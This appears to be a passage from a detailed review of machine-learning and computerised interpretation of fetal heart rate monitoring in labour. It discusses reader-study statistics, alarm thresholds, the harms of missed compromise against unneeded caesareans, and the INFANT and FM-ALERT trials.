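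The three lowest reader ratios all come from the same 100 Czech traces, which were hard to judge, so they are not evidence of unusually poor readers. An average of all the rows would not describe a typical clinician either. According to *Empirical Likelihood Based Summary ROC Curve for Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Studies*, a 2018 statistics paper, sensitivity tends to rise as specificity falls across studies with different thresholds, so pooling the two rates separately gives biased results.

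For the workshop that Georgieva and colleagues reviewed in 2019, five clinicians read 20 of the 300 traces in the test collection. Their majority verdict was right on 14 traces and the programs' on 11. This lead means little, because the organisers had picked traces on which the programs disagreed most or were mostly wrong. The clinicians detected 6 of the 10 acidaemic babies and flagged 2 of the other 10, so their detection rate was 3.0 times their false-positive rate.

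### Matching on the false-positive rate

The 2019 Oxford study matched the network's false-positive rate to the clinicians' so that their detection rates could be compared. It set the network to 15% and cited rates of 16% to 21% for clinical practice, so by those figures the network did not benefit from a higher false-positive rate.

The network detected 32% of acidaemic babies at a false-positive rate of 5%. It could therefore match the clinicians' detection rate with about 210 false alarms among the 4,249 normal births, compared with the clinicians' roughly 640 deliveries for fetal distress.

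If the clinicians' false-positive rate is wrong, matching compares them with the network at the wrong point on its curve. Suppose the clinicians were also worried about another 5% of the normal babies but did not operate, so that their true false-positive rate was 20%. The fair comparison would then be with the network's sensitivity at that rate, which is 58%. The clinicians' sensitivity would rise too, because they would also have been worried about some of the acidaemic babies whom the records count as missed.

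For the rate to reach 58%, staff would have to have been worried about roughly 49 of those 124 babies, or 39%. Among normal babies without a distress delivery, the extra worry covers only 6%. Unrecorded worry would therefore have to be more than six times as common among the missed acidaemic babies as among the normal ones. That ratio is higher than clinicians achieved in any of the reader studies in the table, so an error of this size probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

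A larger error is harder to assess because the published results for the main Oxford test stop at a false-positive rate of 20%. When Farquhar and colleagues asked only whether a trace was abnormal, readers flagged 33% of healthy babies. If ward staff flag healthy babies that often, the published results do not show how many acidaemic babies the network would detect at the same rate.

### Averaging readers with different thresholds

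Reader studies usually report a group's average sensitivity and average false-positive rate. If the readers use different thresholds, these averages understate their skill.

Suppose two readers are equally good at telling compromised babies from unaffected ones, and both operate on the same ROC curve, where sensitivity is the square root of the false-positive rate.

| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
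|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious about intervening | 4% | 20% |
| Quick to intervene | 36% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 20% | 40% |
| Their shared curve at 20% | 20% | 45% |

The average lies below the curve because the curve bends. A program with the same skill as the readers would detect 45% of compromised babies at a false-positive rate of 20%, so it would appear to beat them by five percentage points.

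Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, criticise this practice in medical AI research. They cite a review that found simple averages of this kind in at least 70% of publications comparing clinicians with AI. They propose using a summary ROC curve instead, a method from meta-analysis that fits one curve through all the readers' points and accounts for the link between sensitivity and specificity.

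Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a summary curve to the results of 22 dermatologists from a well-known comparison with a skin cancer network. The area under the dermatologists' curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the network, even though their average point lay inside the network's curve, which suggested that the network was better. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had to read the dermatologists' results off a published graph, and the area under a summary curve also depends on parts of the curve where few or no readers have points. Their reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence against using the simple average than for the dermatologists being better than the network.

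The New Zealand readers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. For immediate action, sensitivity ranged from 23% to 57% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 35%. Readers who flagged more healthy babies generally detected more affected ones (a correlation of about 0.8), as expected if they differed mainly in threshold. Three of the ten did better than the group average on both rates, and none did worse on both. A simple curve fitted to the ten readers, of the same type as in the invented example, gives a sensitivity of about 43% at their average false-positive rate of 13%. Averaging therefore understates their sensitivity by only about two percentage points.

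The average correctly describes the service a hospital provides, even though it understates the skill of the clinicians. A woman in labour cannot choose her clinician's threshold, and a hospital whose staff behave like the two invented readers does detect 40% of compromised babies at a false-positive rate of 20%. The Oxford delivery records can only describe a service, because they combine the decisions of many clinicians over many years. Part of the network's lead could come from applying one threshold to every baby, and the hospital might gain some of the same benefit if its staff agreed on when to act.

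Researchers could obtain a curve for each clinician by asking for a graded rating of concern instead of a yes or no. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer say this works with a scale of at least five levels, but object that such scales are often unfamiliar in clinical practice. Their objection is weaker for CTG, because staff already grade traces as normal, suspicious or pathological. Those three grades give two operating points, as the FIGO rows show.

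### Chance and paired tests

With 180 acidaemic babies in the 2019 test, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 38% for the clinicians' detection rate of 31%, and 46% to 60% for the network's 53%. The false-positive rate is much more precise, at about 14% to 16%, because it comes from 4,249 normal births. The network's detection rate also varied across five training runs, by about 3.5 percentage points either side of the median.

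Separate intervals do not use the fact that the clinicians and the network judged the same babies. A paired test does. McNemar's test sets aside the babies on whom the two methods agree and asks whether the disagreements favour one of them. If the program alone flagged b compromised babies and the clinicians alone flagged c, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the two methods were equally sensitive.

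The 2019 study does not report b and c, but its totals limit their possible values. The network detected about 95 babies and the clinicians about 56, so b − c is 39 regardless of how much the two groups overlap. If the network detected every baby the clinicians detected, b + c is 39 and the statistic is 39. If they had no detections in common, b + c is 151 and the statistic is about 10. Even then, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is only about 0.002.

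The overlap also determines how many acidaemic babies the network and the clinicians would detect between them. If the network detected every baby that the clinicians did, the combined rate would be 53%. With no overlap, it would be 84%. A hospital considering the network as an extra alarm needs this combined rate, which can't be calculated from the separate sensitivities alone.

The 2017 results are less certain. Georgieva and colleagues used a chi-squared test, and the published p-values match their counts only if the clinicians and OxSys are treated as having judged different babies. For severe and moderate compromise together, OxSys detected 302 babies and the clinicians 261. McNemar's test, which is for paired data, would give a p-value of about 0.08 if no baby was detected by both, and a much smaller one if both detected mostly the same babies. Some overlap is likely because both respond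 to deep or frequent decelerations, so the published p-value of 0.03 may understate the evidence for a difference.

A paired analysis probably wouldn't change the conclusion for severe compromise alone. OxSys detected ten more babies than the clinicians did, but this difference would be significant only if OxSys also flagged at least about 63 of the 71 babies the clinicians detected. Its lower false-positive rate in the normal group is significant however many babies both flagged.

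When several readers judge a set of cases, the results vary by chance with both the readers and the babies included. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer found that researchers who average the two rates nearly always calculate intervals from the number of cases and ignore the number of readers. Ignoring it matters most with fewer than ten readers. In one chest X-ray study, the developers reported that their program was significantly better than four radiologists, but the area under the radiologists' summary curve was 0.73, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.83, which includes the program's 0.77.

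The 2026 website study by Ben M’Barek and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because its intervals do not account for how few babies the readers judged. The published interval for unassisted sensitivity is 46.5% to 52.0%. With only 50 acidaemic babies, it would be about 35% to 63% if all readers had given the same answer for each baby. Readers often disagreed, so the correct interval is wider than the published one but narrower than this.

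### One threshold, different signals

To report sensitivity at a false-positive rate of exactly 15%, researchers find the threshold by looking at the outcomes of the test births. On a ward, staff would have to set the threshold in advance, and the same threshold can produce quite different false-positive rates in different groups of births.

The 2019 Oxford study grouped its test births by the quality of the heart rate signal and kept the network's threshold the same:

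| Signal quality | Share of test births | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Excellent | 52% | 43% | 9% | 4.8 |
| Good | 31% | 57% | 15% | 3.8 |
| Mediocre | 9% | 69% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Poor | 8% | 59% | 37% | 1.6 |

The overall rate of about 15% is an average across these four groups. If another hospital had half as many excellent signals, the same share of good ones, and the rest split about equally between mediocre and poor, its false-positive rate would be about 20%, even with the same program and equally healthy babies.

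A separate threshold for each level of signal quality would keep the false-positive rate at 15%, but it would not restore the information lost in a poor signal. The network separated the two groups of babies worst when the signal was poor, and a stricter threshold for those recordings would lower its sensitivity. The study also does not show how the clinicians' rates varied with signal quality, so their single pair of rates may average over a similar pattern.

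The same difficulty arises with guidelines. Ekengård, Cardell and Herbst report in *Evaluation of CTG guidelines and their impact on clinical decision* that Sweden's former template had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10% in the first stage of labour, but 87% and 44% in the second. The ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate fell from 9.5 to 2.0, although the written rules were the same in both stages.

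The study of the Oxford network gives sensitivities for Lyon and Brno at the same four false-positive rates, which requires finding new thresholds from each hospital's own outcomes. The results therefore do not show how well the network's original threshold would work at another hospital. A hospital adopting such a program could also set a threshold from its own past births. About 1,200 unaffected births would be enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 15% to within two percentage points. If 4% of babies were acidaemic, as in the Oxford data, those records would include only about 50 acidaemic babies, and the sensitivity would remain uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way.

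## What missed cases and false alarms cost mothers and babies

The table scales the 2017 Oxford counts by Georgieva and colleagues to 1,000 births, because a false-positive rate of 16% is easier to understand as a number of women.

| Outcome | Babies | Distress deliveries | OxSys alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe compromise | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Moderate compromise | 26.9 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Mild compromise | 140.3 | 31.5 | 34.6 |
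| Normal | 824.6 | 134.6 | 118.9 |

About 35 babies in 1,000 had severe or moderate compromise. Clinicians delivered about 11 of them for distress but not the other 24, 5 of whom were severely compromised. For the same reason, they delivered about 135 babies who had normal outcomes, about 40 of them by caesarean. OxSys would have flagged about 13 of the 35 compromised babies and 119 of the normal ones. For severe compromise alone, it would have identified one more baby than clinicians did in every 2,300 births.

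The two false-positive counts do not represent the same harm, because an alarm does not always lead to an operation. The 135 women all had an operation, although some of those operations may have prevented compromise. After an OxSys alarm, staff might have started by treating the likely cause or calling a senior doctor. If they had operated after one false alarm in three, the program would have led to about 40 unneeded operations. Some of these would have been in addition to the 135, unless staff also refrained from operating when the program gave no alarm.

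The benefits are just as hard to compare. The 11 babies clinicians "detected" were born compromised despite the operation, and an OxSys alarm would have helped a baby only if staff had acted on it in time.

### The harm from an unneeded operation

Crispin, Mol and colleagues (2024), in *Women's preferences for caesarean or vaginal birth*, collected estimates of how planned caesareans compare with vaginal births. Caesareans add about 4 major infections per 1,000 women. In later pregnancies, they add about 10 uterine ruptures (tears in the wall of the uterus) and 0.6 cases of placenta accreta (growth of the placenta into that wall) per 1,000. About 30 fewer women per 1,000 have another live birth after a caesarean, though some may have chosen not to have more children. Breathing problems are nearly twice as common in babies born at term by caesarean. But about 60 fewer women per 1,000 have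 urinary incontinence.

Caesareans for fetal distress are emergencies, which carry higher risks than planned ones. According to a patient leaflet from Salisbury Foundation Trust, an English hospital trust, a planned caesarean doubles the risk of a blood clot and an emergency one quadruples it. The leaflet gives a wound infection rate of 2 to 7 per 100 caesareans, with a higher risk in emergencies.

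At those rates, the 40 caesareans in the normal group would cause one to three wound infections. If all 40 women became pregnant again, there would also be one extra uterine rupture per about 2,500 births in the original group. A rupture can cut off the baby's oxygen, so an unneeded caesarean may put the mother's next baby at risk.

The other 95 operations were forceps or vacuum births. These leave no scar on the uterus, but they can tear the muscle around the mother's anus and injure the baby's head. Some of these women would have needed forceps soon anyway because the second stage had gone on too long, so the decision caused less extra harm.

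### The harm from missed oxygen shortage, and how much is preventable

According to *OptiNeoCare*, the protocol for a French study of newborn care, about 1.6 babies per 1,000 develop encephalopathy from oxygen shortage. Between 15% and 20% of them die, and about 30% of the survivors are at risk of moderate to severe disability. That amounts to death or serious disability in about two of every 3,000 births. Most of the 24 babies whom the Oxford clinicians did not deliver for distress had low cord pH without severe compromise, so counting every one as a death or serious disability would greatly exaggerate the harm.

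Estimates of how much of this harm is preventable vary widely. Each Baby Counts, a British programme, reviewed deaths and severe brain injuries after labour at term. Its reviewers judged that different care might have changed the outcome for 714 babies born in 2017, or 72% of cases, according to Nursery World's *A third of UK baby deaths avoidable*. Medical Xpress' *New report reveals improvement of local investigations into baby deaths* (2018) gives the share in the previous report as almost three-quarters. *OptiNeoCare* cites a French audit in which half of the cases were judged "possibly or certainly avoidable".

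The review *Neonatal encephalopathy* describes a Western Australian study in which Badawi and colleagues compared 164 babies who had moderate or severe encephalopathy with 400 who did not. They found risk factors only from before labour in 69% of the affected babies, and only from labour itself in 5%.

Neither kind of evidence measures preventability well. Reviewers know that the baby came to harm, and "might have" is a low standard. The Australian team had no cord blood results or CTG findings, so it could have missed oxygen shortage in labour. A risk factor from before labour also doesn't mean that the injury happened before labour. A poorly grown baby, for example, may be one that a prompt caesarean would save. Specialists consulted for *Improving UK data on avoidable perinatal brain injury* considered the lack of an agreed definition of "avoidable" an important problem in itself.

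The trace can help to separate preventable injuries from those that happened before monitoring began. *Fetal heart rate evolution patterns in cerebral palsy*, a nationwide study of children whose births involved cord complications, classes an injury as potentially preventable if the first trace was normal and later ones clearly deteriorated. If the trace is abnormal from the start, the injury may already have happened, in which case an alarm would count as a detection but could not prevent the injury.

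Severe injury has also become less common in England. Maternity and Newborn Safety Investigations (MNSI) examines possible brain injuries in term babies whose mothers had been in labour. Referrals fell from 657 in 2020/21 to 431 in 2024/25, and confirmed severe injuries fell from 248 to 138. The falling birth rate explains only part of the decline, and deaths during labour or soon after birth did not rise. MNSI suggests that better care may be one reason. If so, better care has left fewer injuries for a new machine-learning tool to prevent.

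### Predictive value when the target is brain injury

The share of warnings that count as correct depends on which harm staff want to prevent. Every row of the next table uses the same Oxford deliveries and alarms, and only the outcome that makes a warning correct changes.

| Outcome | Correct distress deliveries | Correct OxSys alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any compromise, including mild | 24% | 29% |
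| Severe or moderate compromise | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Severe compromise | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Encephalopathy | about 0.5% | about 0.6% |

The last row is an estimate that assumes clinicians and OxSys flagged the group's 51 babies with encephalopathy as often as they flagged other severely compromised babies. Even if staff had delivered all 51 for distress, these babies would have accounted for only 1.3% of distress deliveries.

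If every alarm led to an operation, a positive predictive value of 0.5% would mean 199 operations for babies without encephalopathy for each one for a baby with it. Whether that is too many depends on how much worse the injury is than the operation, and on how often operating prevents the injury.

### What a threshold says about values

In *Intrapartum electronic fetal heart rate monitoring to predict acidemia at birth* (2024), McCoy, Levine and colleagues trained deep-learning models on traces from a large American health system. Their final dataset held 10,182 recordings, and 9.1% of the babies had a cord pH below 7.15. The abstract gives a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 48% and a positive predictive value of 30% for that cut-off.

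These three figures cannot all be right. In 1,000 such births, the model would flag 82 of the 91 acidaemic babies and 473 of the other 909, which gives a predictive value of 15%. The abstract may have swapped the first two figures, since a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 90% would give 32%. Or the figures may be for predicting a pH below 7.20, which 20.9% of the babies had, and the predictive value would then be 31%.

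The published rates and the swapped ones can represent two hypothetical programs. The high-alarm program detects 82 of 91 acidaemic babies and falsely flags 473 others. The low-alarm program detects 44 and falsely flags 91 others. Choosing between them means deciding whether 38 more detections are worth 382 more false alarms, about 10 for each extra detection.

Any threshold for operating depends on the same judgement. If one missed case is as bad as R unneeded operations, and a baby's risk of compromise is p, the expected harm is pR from waiting and 1 − p from operating. Operating is therefore better when p is greater than 1/(R + 1). *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example from cancer, in which a missed case is four times as bad as an unneeded procedure, so the threshold is 20%. If a missed case were 19 times as bad, the threshold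 would be 5%.

Any threshold implies how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, even if developers chose it for other reasons. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a heart study, shows how to calculate this number from the threshold. At a threshold of p, one missed case counts as much as (1 − p)/p false alarms. For the 2019 Oxford network, raising the false-positive rate from 10% to 15% adds about 13 false alarms for each extra acidaemic baby detected, and raising it from 15% to 20% adds about 24. The 15% setting, which the team matched to the clinicians, is therefore the best of the four published settings only for someone who thinks that missing a baby with a pH below 7.05 is as bad as 13 to 24 false alarms.

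### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. It comes from decision curve analysis, which *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* credits to Vickers and Elkin. For n births and a threshold p:

Net benefit = (correct flags / n) − (false flags / n) × p / (1 − p)

The last factor equals 1/R, so each false alarm cancels a fraction of a correct one. Researchers in Tanzania have used this measure for a birth outcome, in *Prediction of low Apgar score at five minutes following labor induction intervention*. The next table applies the measure to the two imaginary programs, assuming that every flag leads to an operation.

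| Per 1,000 births | High-alarm program | Low-alarm program | Operate on everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acidaemic babies flagged | 82 | 44 | 91 |
| Other babies flagged | 473 | 91 | 909 |
| Net benefit if a missed case equals 19 operations | 57 | 39 | 43 |
| Net benefit if a missed case equals 4 operations | −36 | 21 | −136 |

A net benefit of 57 is equivalent to detecting 57 acidaemic babies with no false alarms. If one missed case is considered as harmful as 19 unnecessary operations, the high-alarm program is better. If it is considered as harmful as 4, the low-alarm program is better, and the high-alarm program does more harm than never operating.

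The rate of 19 looks too high for a pH below 7.15, because at that rate operating on every woman would be better than using the low-alarm program. The calculation also assumes that operating prevents all the harm in the babies flagged correctly. If it prevented half of that harm, a rate of 19 would fall to 9.5, and the low-alarm program would be slightly better.

By the same measure, OxSys did better than the Oxford clinicians no matter how many false alarms are considered as bad as one missed case, because it correctly flagged more cases and raised fewer false alarms. But this comparison treats an OxSys alarm as equivalent to an operation.

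### Who should set the exchange rate

Women's answers imply a very high R when the harm is severe. Walker, McCarthy and colleagues (2007), in *Cesarean delivery or vaginal birth*, asked 600 women in late pregnancy how much extra risk of death or serious disability for the baby they would accept to avoid a caesarean. The median answer was 10 in 10,000, which implies that one such outcome counts as much as about 1,000 caesareans. The median among 294 staff and medical students was similar, at 13 in 10,000.

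These answers do not apply directly to cord pH, because most acidaemic babies come to no lasting harm. In the Danish registers, 2% of babies with a pH below 7.10 and 0.6% of those below 7.20 died or became severely ill. If the risk below 7.15 lies between these figures, missing one such baby would be as bad as 6 to 20 caesareans. The two imaginary programs are equally good when the number is about 10, so the median answer does not settle which is better. Some severely ill babies recover fully and a caesarean would not save all the others, so the true number is probably towards the lower end, which favours the low-alarm program.

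The women's answers varied widely around the median, from 1 to 5,000 in 10,000, and those who had chosen care with fewer interventions, such as a birth centre, tolerated more risk. Crispin and colleagues asked 211 women expecting their first baby to choose between imaginary births. The women gave most weight to avoiding unplanned intervention, which favoured a planned caesarean, and then to the chance of having another baby, which favoured a vaginal birth. Both surveys asked about choices before labour, and a woman's view may change once labour has begun.

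Labour is also a bad time to ask a woman about her attitude to risk. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, based on interviews with 17 mothers and other birth parents in England, notes that women may have to decide under pressure while in pain or on drugs, and that research on CTG has largely left out patients' views. Staff could discuss this attitude during pregnancy, much as the Winton Centre's decision aid *Choosing how to have your baby* (2026) encourages women to think about pain relief before labour starts.

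How a tool displays risk also affects who weighs missed cases against false alarms. In *Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool*, Tome, Laurent and colleagues (2026) describe Fit4Labour, an Oxford tool that shows the risk of severe compromise both as a number and as green, amber or red. Whoever set the threshold between amber and red has already made part of the value judgement, while the number leaves more of it to the woman and her clinician.

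Staff also have reasons to prefer more alarms. In the UK, the settlement for one avoidable case of cerebral palsy can exceed £20 million, and a mother who has an unneeded caesarean is unlikely to win a comparable sum. Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed 13 English obstetricians and midwives for *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, and they said that fear of litigation makes them more averse to risk. One obstetrician said, "I don't want low risk, I want none." Accepting no risk at all would mean an infinite R and a caesarean for every woman. Stored alarms could add to the pressure, because a lawyer could later ask why staff had ignored one. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, still recommends recording alarms and overrides, because hospitals need these records to check whether a system is safe. It also warns that the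 right to override a program is of little use if staff have no time to examine the trace.

Staff who hear mostly false alarms may stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. In a hospital with 5,000 monitored labours a year, the high-alarm program would flag between seven and eight women a day, and the low-alarm program about two. If staff ignored a random half of the high-alarm program's flags, its effective sensitivity would fall to 45% and its false-positive rate to 26%. The low-alarm program, if staff responded to all its flags, would then have a higher sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate, so it would be better whatever the exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms.

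A ward cannot easily use a different alarm threshold for every woman. The hospital could set one threshold for calling a senior clinician to the bedside, based on how many calls its staff can answer properly, and publish how many false alarms it accepts to avoid one missed case. The decision to operate could then follow the woman's own view of the risk.

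## Whether outperforming clinicians has improved births

An alarm helps a baby only if it comes in time, gives staff information they did not already have, and leads them to give a treatment that works. Detection rates measure none of this. In the 2019 Oxford result, the network detected 53% of acidaemic babies and clinicians detected 31%. If the network flags every baby that clinicians deliver for distress, it adds 22 others per 100 acidaemic babies. The next three percentages are invented for illustration. If 60% of the extra alarms came in time, staff acted on 70% of these, and half of the treatments prevented acidaemia, about 5 of the 22 babies would be spared it. An earlier alarm might also help some babies whom staff delivered too late. Two large British trials have tested the whole sequence, from alarm to outcome, with earlier programs.

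### The INFANT trial

The INFANT software, made by the British company K2 Medical Systems, runs on an electronic record system that displays the trace at the bedside and elsewhere on the ward. It checks the signal, measures the usual features of the trace and grades the overall pattern. Alerts are blue for mild abnormalities, yellow for moderate ones and red for severe ones. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN Registry, *A multicentre randomised controlled trial of an intelligent system* (2008), describes a "why" button that let staff see the software's reasoning. The software did not advise staff on what to do.

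The trial was based on the idea that staff often misread traces. Brocklehurst (2016) called this the most likely reason why monitoring had not fulfilled its potential in the trial's protocol, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*. The software's published validation gave grounds for optimism, since it included the 1995 British study in which a rule-based program performed about as well as 17 experts. But that program recommended when to deliver, while the trial version only raised alerts.

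Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, randomised 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland and analysed 46,042 of them. Staff saw the trace for both groups but received the software's alerts for only one. A poor outcome meant the baby's death during labour or in the first 28 days, encephalopathy treated with cooling, or at least 48 hours in a neonatal unit with signs of compromise at birth.

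| Outcome | Alerts on (23,263 babies) | Alerts off (23,351 babies) | Adjusted risk ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any poor outcome | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82–1.25) |
| Death | 7 | 6 | not given |
| Encephalopathy treated with cooling | 18 | 21 | 0.86 (95% interval 0.46–1.61) |
| Prolonged neonatal admission | 147 | 144 | 1.02 (95% interval 0.81–1.29) |
| Metabolic acidosis, where measured | 148 (1.1%) | 131 (1.0%) | 1.12 (99% interval 0.82–1.52) |
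| Operation wholly or partly for distress | 6,052 (26.0%) | 5,861 (25.1%) | 1.04 (99% interval 1.00–1.08) |

The alerts neither improved outcomes nor reduced operations. The trial provides weaker evidence about the most serious harm, because prolonged admissions made up 85% of the poor outcomes. Death or cooling affected 25 babies with alerts and 27 without, which is compatible with the alerts doing anything from nearly halving the risk to raising it by 60%.

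Parents of 7,066 children returned a questionnaire when their child was two, and 6,707 of the children had enough data for the main analysis. The average development score was 98.0 with alerts and 97.2 without, a difference that chance could easily explain, and four children in each group had cerebral palsy. But the team followed up only children without a poor outcome at birth, and only about 56% of the families replied. The follow-up therefore cannot show whether alerts reduced disability among the sickest babies.

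In INFANT, staff could record both fetal distress and failure to progress as reasons for an operation, and they did so in 3,373 (28%) of the 11,913 operations that involved distress. The form used for the Oxford benchmark allowed only one reason, so an appreciable share of its operations involving distress could have been recorded under failure to progress.

### FM-ALERT

The second trial, FM-ALERT, tested Omniview-SisPorto, another program whose readings had agreed well with experts'. Nunes, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues randomised 7,730 women at five British hospitals between 2011 and 2014 (*Central fetal monitoring with and without computer analysis*). Metabolic acidosis occurred in 16 of 3,961 cases with computer alerts (0.40%) and 22 of 3,769 with visual reading alone (0.58%). The relative risk was 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.31. There was no significant difference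 in operations.

This result is inconclusive. The team had planned to detect a fall in acidosis from 2.8% to 1.8%, but the condition turned out to be about a fifth as common as expected, at 0.58%. Detecting the same proportional fall from that rate would have taken roughly 35,000 women. INFANT had acidosis results for 27,350 babies and found slightly more cases with alerts than without, so it does not support a hopeful reading of FM-ALERT.

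FM-ALERT was a large randomised trial of Omniview-SisPorto, although *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* (Devoe, 2025) states that there has been none. The review cites a Portuguese hospital where encephalopathy and caesareans both fell over 14 years of using the program. Other changes in maternity care may have contributed to those falls, so the randomised comparison is the better guide to the program's effect.

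### Why the alerts made so little difference

One explanation is that staff had already noticed the problems that triggered the alerts. After the trial, INFANT's investigators ran the software on traces from the alerts-off group to find out when it would have raised alerts. The median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes in both groups. If red alerts had revealed dangers that staff had missed, and staff had responded by delivering the baby, that time should have been shorter in the group that saw the alerts.

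False alerts may have reduced the effect. An expert who reviewed 473 traces judged the last red alert valid in only 58%. In another 27% the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat, and in 8% the software had misread accelerations. Yellow alerts appeared in about three-quarters of labours, too many to identify the babies in danger. About 11% of women had a red alert and 0.7% of babies had a poor outcome, so at most about 7% of labours with a red alert can have ended in a poor outcome.

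Staff paid some attention to the software. They took scalp blood samples from 10.3% of women in the alerts-on group and 9.5% of those in the alerts-off group, and yellow alerts were 13% less frequent in the alerts-on group. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have reduced oxytocin after a first alert and so prevented further ones, though they have no direct evidence. The response also seems to have varied by hospital. In the trial's full report (Brocklehurst, 2018), the difference between groups ranged from 21% fewer yellow alerts with alerts on at one hospital to 31% more at another.

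A panel reviewed the care of 71 babies who had both a poor outcome and metabolic acidosis, and judged that better care might have changed the outcome for 27 of them, 14 with alerts and 13 without. Brocklehurst and colleagues report that in most of these 27 cases staff seemed to have recognised the abnormality but then managed it badly. An alert that names no action does little to prevent poor management after staff have recognised a problem.

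The review also suggests that the trial had little room to show an improvement. If staff had prevented the poor outcomes of all 13 babies in the alerts-off group, the total there would have fallen from 171 to 158, an 8% reduction that the trial was too small to detect. The possible reduction may be larger, because the panel did not assess most of the other 158 babies, many of whom had no measured acidosis.

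Imitating experts probably also limited the software, since it had no obvious way to find dangers that experts overlook. The two trials cannot separate this cause from others, because neither compared a program that imitates experts with one trained on outcomes.

Critics have blamed the trial's design instead. Michael Belfort and Steven Clark raised the problem in a comment published with the INFANT results. Robert Keith, a co-investigator on the trial who had led the software's validation studies, objected in a letter entitled "The INFANT study-a flawed design foreseen". Devoe and the 2019 workshop review both object that staff who learned from the alerts could also have become better at reading the traces of women monitored without them.

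If learning from the alerts had improved care in both groups, outcomes should have been good in both, and in some respects they were. There were 0.3 deaths per 1,000 births, compared with the 1.05 the planners had expected, and 0.8 babies per 1,000 were cooled, compared with an expected 1.3. But the women who took part may have been at lower risk than the planners assumed, and prolonged admissions were more common than expected. The groups also differed in blood sampling and yellow alerts, so learning had not made their care identical. Brocklehurst and colleagues had anticipated the objection and argued that some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns however much they practise, and would benefit only while the alerts were on. Learning may have reduced the difference between the groups, but it could have hidden a large benefit only if it was almost complete.

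### What the trials leave open for networks trained on outcomes

INFANT and Omniview-SisPorto apply rules to the features that clinicians already look for. The Oxford networks learned from babies' condition at birth and could respond to patterns that no guideline mentions. If the older systems' alerts failed because staff had already seen the problem, such a network might succeed by flagging babies whom staff had missed. The 2019 study does not report how far the network's detections overlapped with the clinicians', so it does not show whether the network would do this.

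If the main failure came after recognition, a better detector would help much less. Some newer networks also share other limits of the old software. NIHR's *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour does not improve outcomes* notes that INFANT did not account for the length and progress of labour or for meconium, and the 2019 Oxford network also omits them.

In a commentary on the trial, *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017) conclude that adding decision-support software to CTG is unlikely to improve outcomes. Evidence from rule-based programs does not support so broad a conclusion. They recommend recording the baby's brain activity and a more detailed electrocardiogram instead, and two of the four researchers have patent interests in such methods.

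Devoe favours the Fetal Reserve Index, a score he is helping to develop. It combines the trace with risk factors and prompts staff to treat the cause of a problem. In one study, emergency operative deliveries fell from 17.3% to 4.0% when staff used the score. But the study included only women whose babies did well, so it cannot show that operating less often was safe.

### Products and research in 2025 and 2026

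A deep-learning program can still imitate expert reading, as INFANT does. GE HealthCare's algorithm does so because Pardasani and colleagues trained it on clinicians' labels. *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026) formally reports the company's comparison of the algorithm with nurses, which used stored traces from 2013 to 2024. GE HealthCare describes the algorithm as research, separate from its current product, CareIntellect for Perinatal, which brings data together on one screen.

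Regulators can clear a device on much narrower evidence than a demonstrated benefit to babies. GE HealthCare's *Novii+ Wireless Maternal and Fetal Monitoring Solution Cleared by the FDA* announces that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a wireless patch that measures and displays heart rates and contractions. The company used the 510(k) route, under which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This clearance covers measurement and is not evidence that a program recognises danger better than staff.

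Evidence on patient outcomes is also scarce across medical AI. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

Recent work on labour has mostly not tested whether these tools improve births. The 2026 DeepCTG experiment randomised stored traces rather than women. The Oxford group's study of Fit4Labour, by Tome and colleagues, examined whether staff found the tool usable. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics* finds that studies of models that predict the type of delivery usually lack evidence that acting on a prediction improves outcomes.

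The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding new signals as well as new software through Making Obstetrics Care Smart, a four-year, $90.7 million programme. Health Data Management's *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027* (2026) reports that the programme's teams will then begin testing how to turn several measurements into a single result for staff. The programme manager, Kate Arnold, gave no results for patients in the November 2026 talk that the article covers.

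Dartmouth (2026) describes one of the eight teams, which has a first-year contract of up to $5 million. Its system will combine a sensor in the mother's ear with a belt that tracks her contractions and the baby's heartbeat and movements. The system is meant to identify the cause of a problem and suggest what to do next, which INFANT did not attempt.

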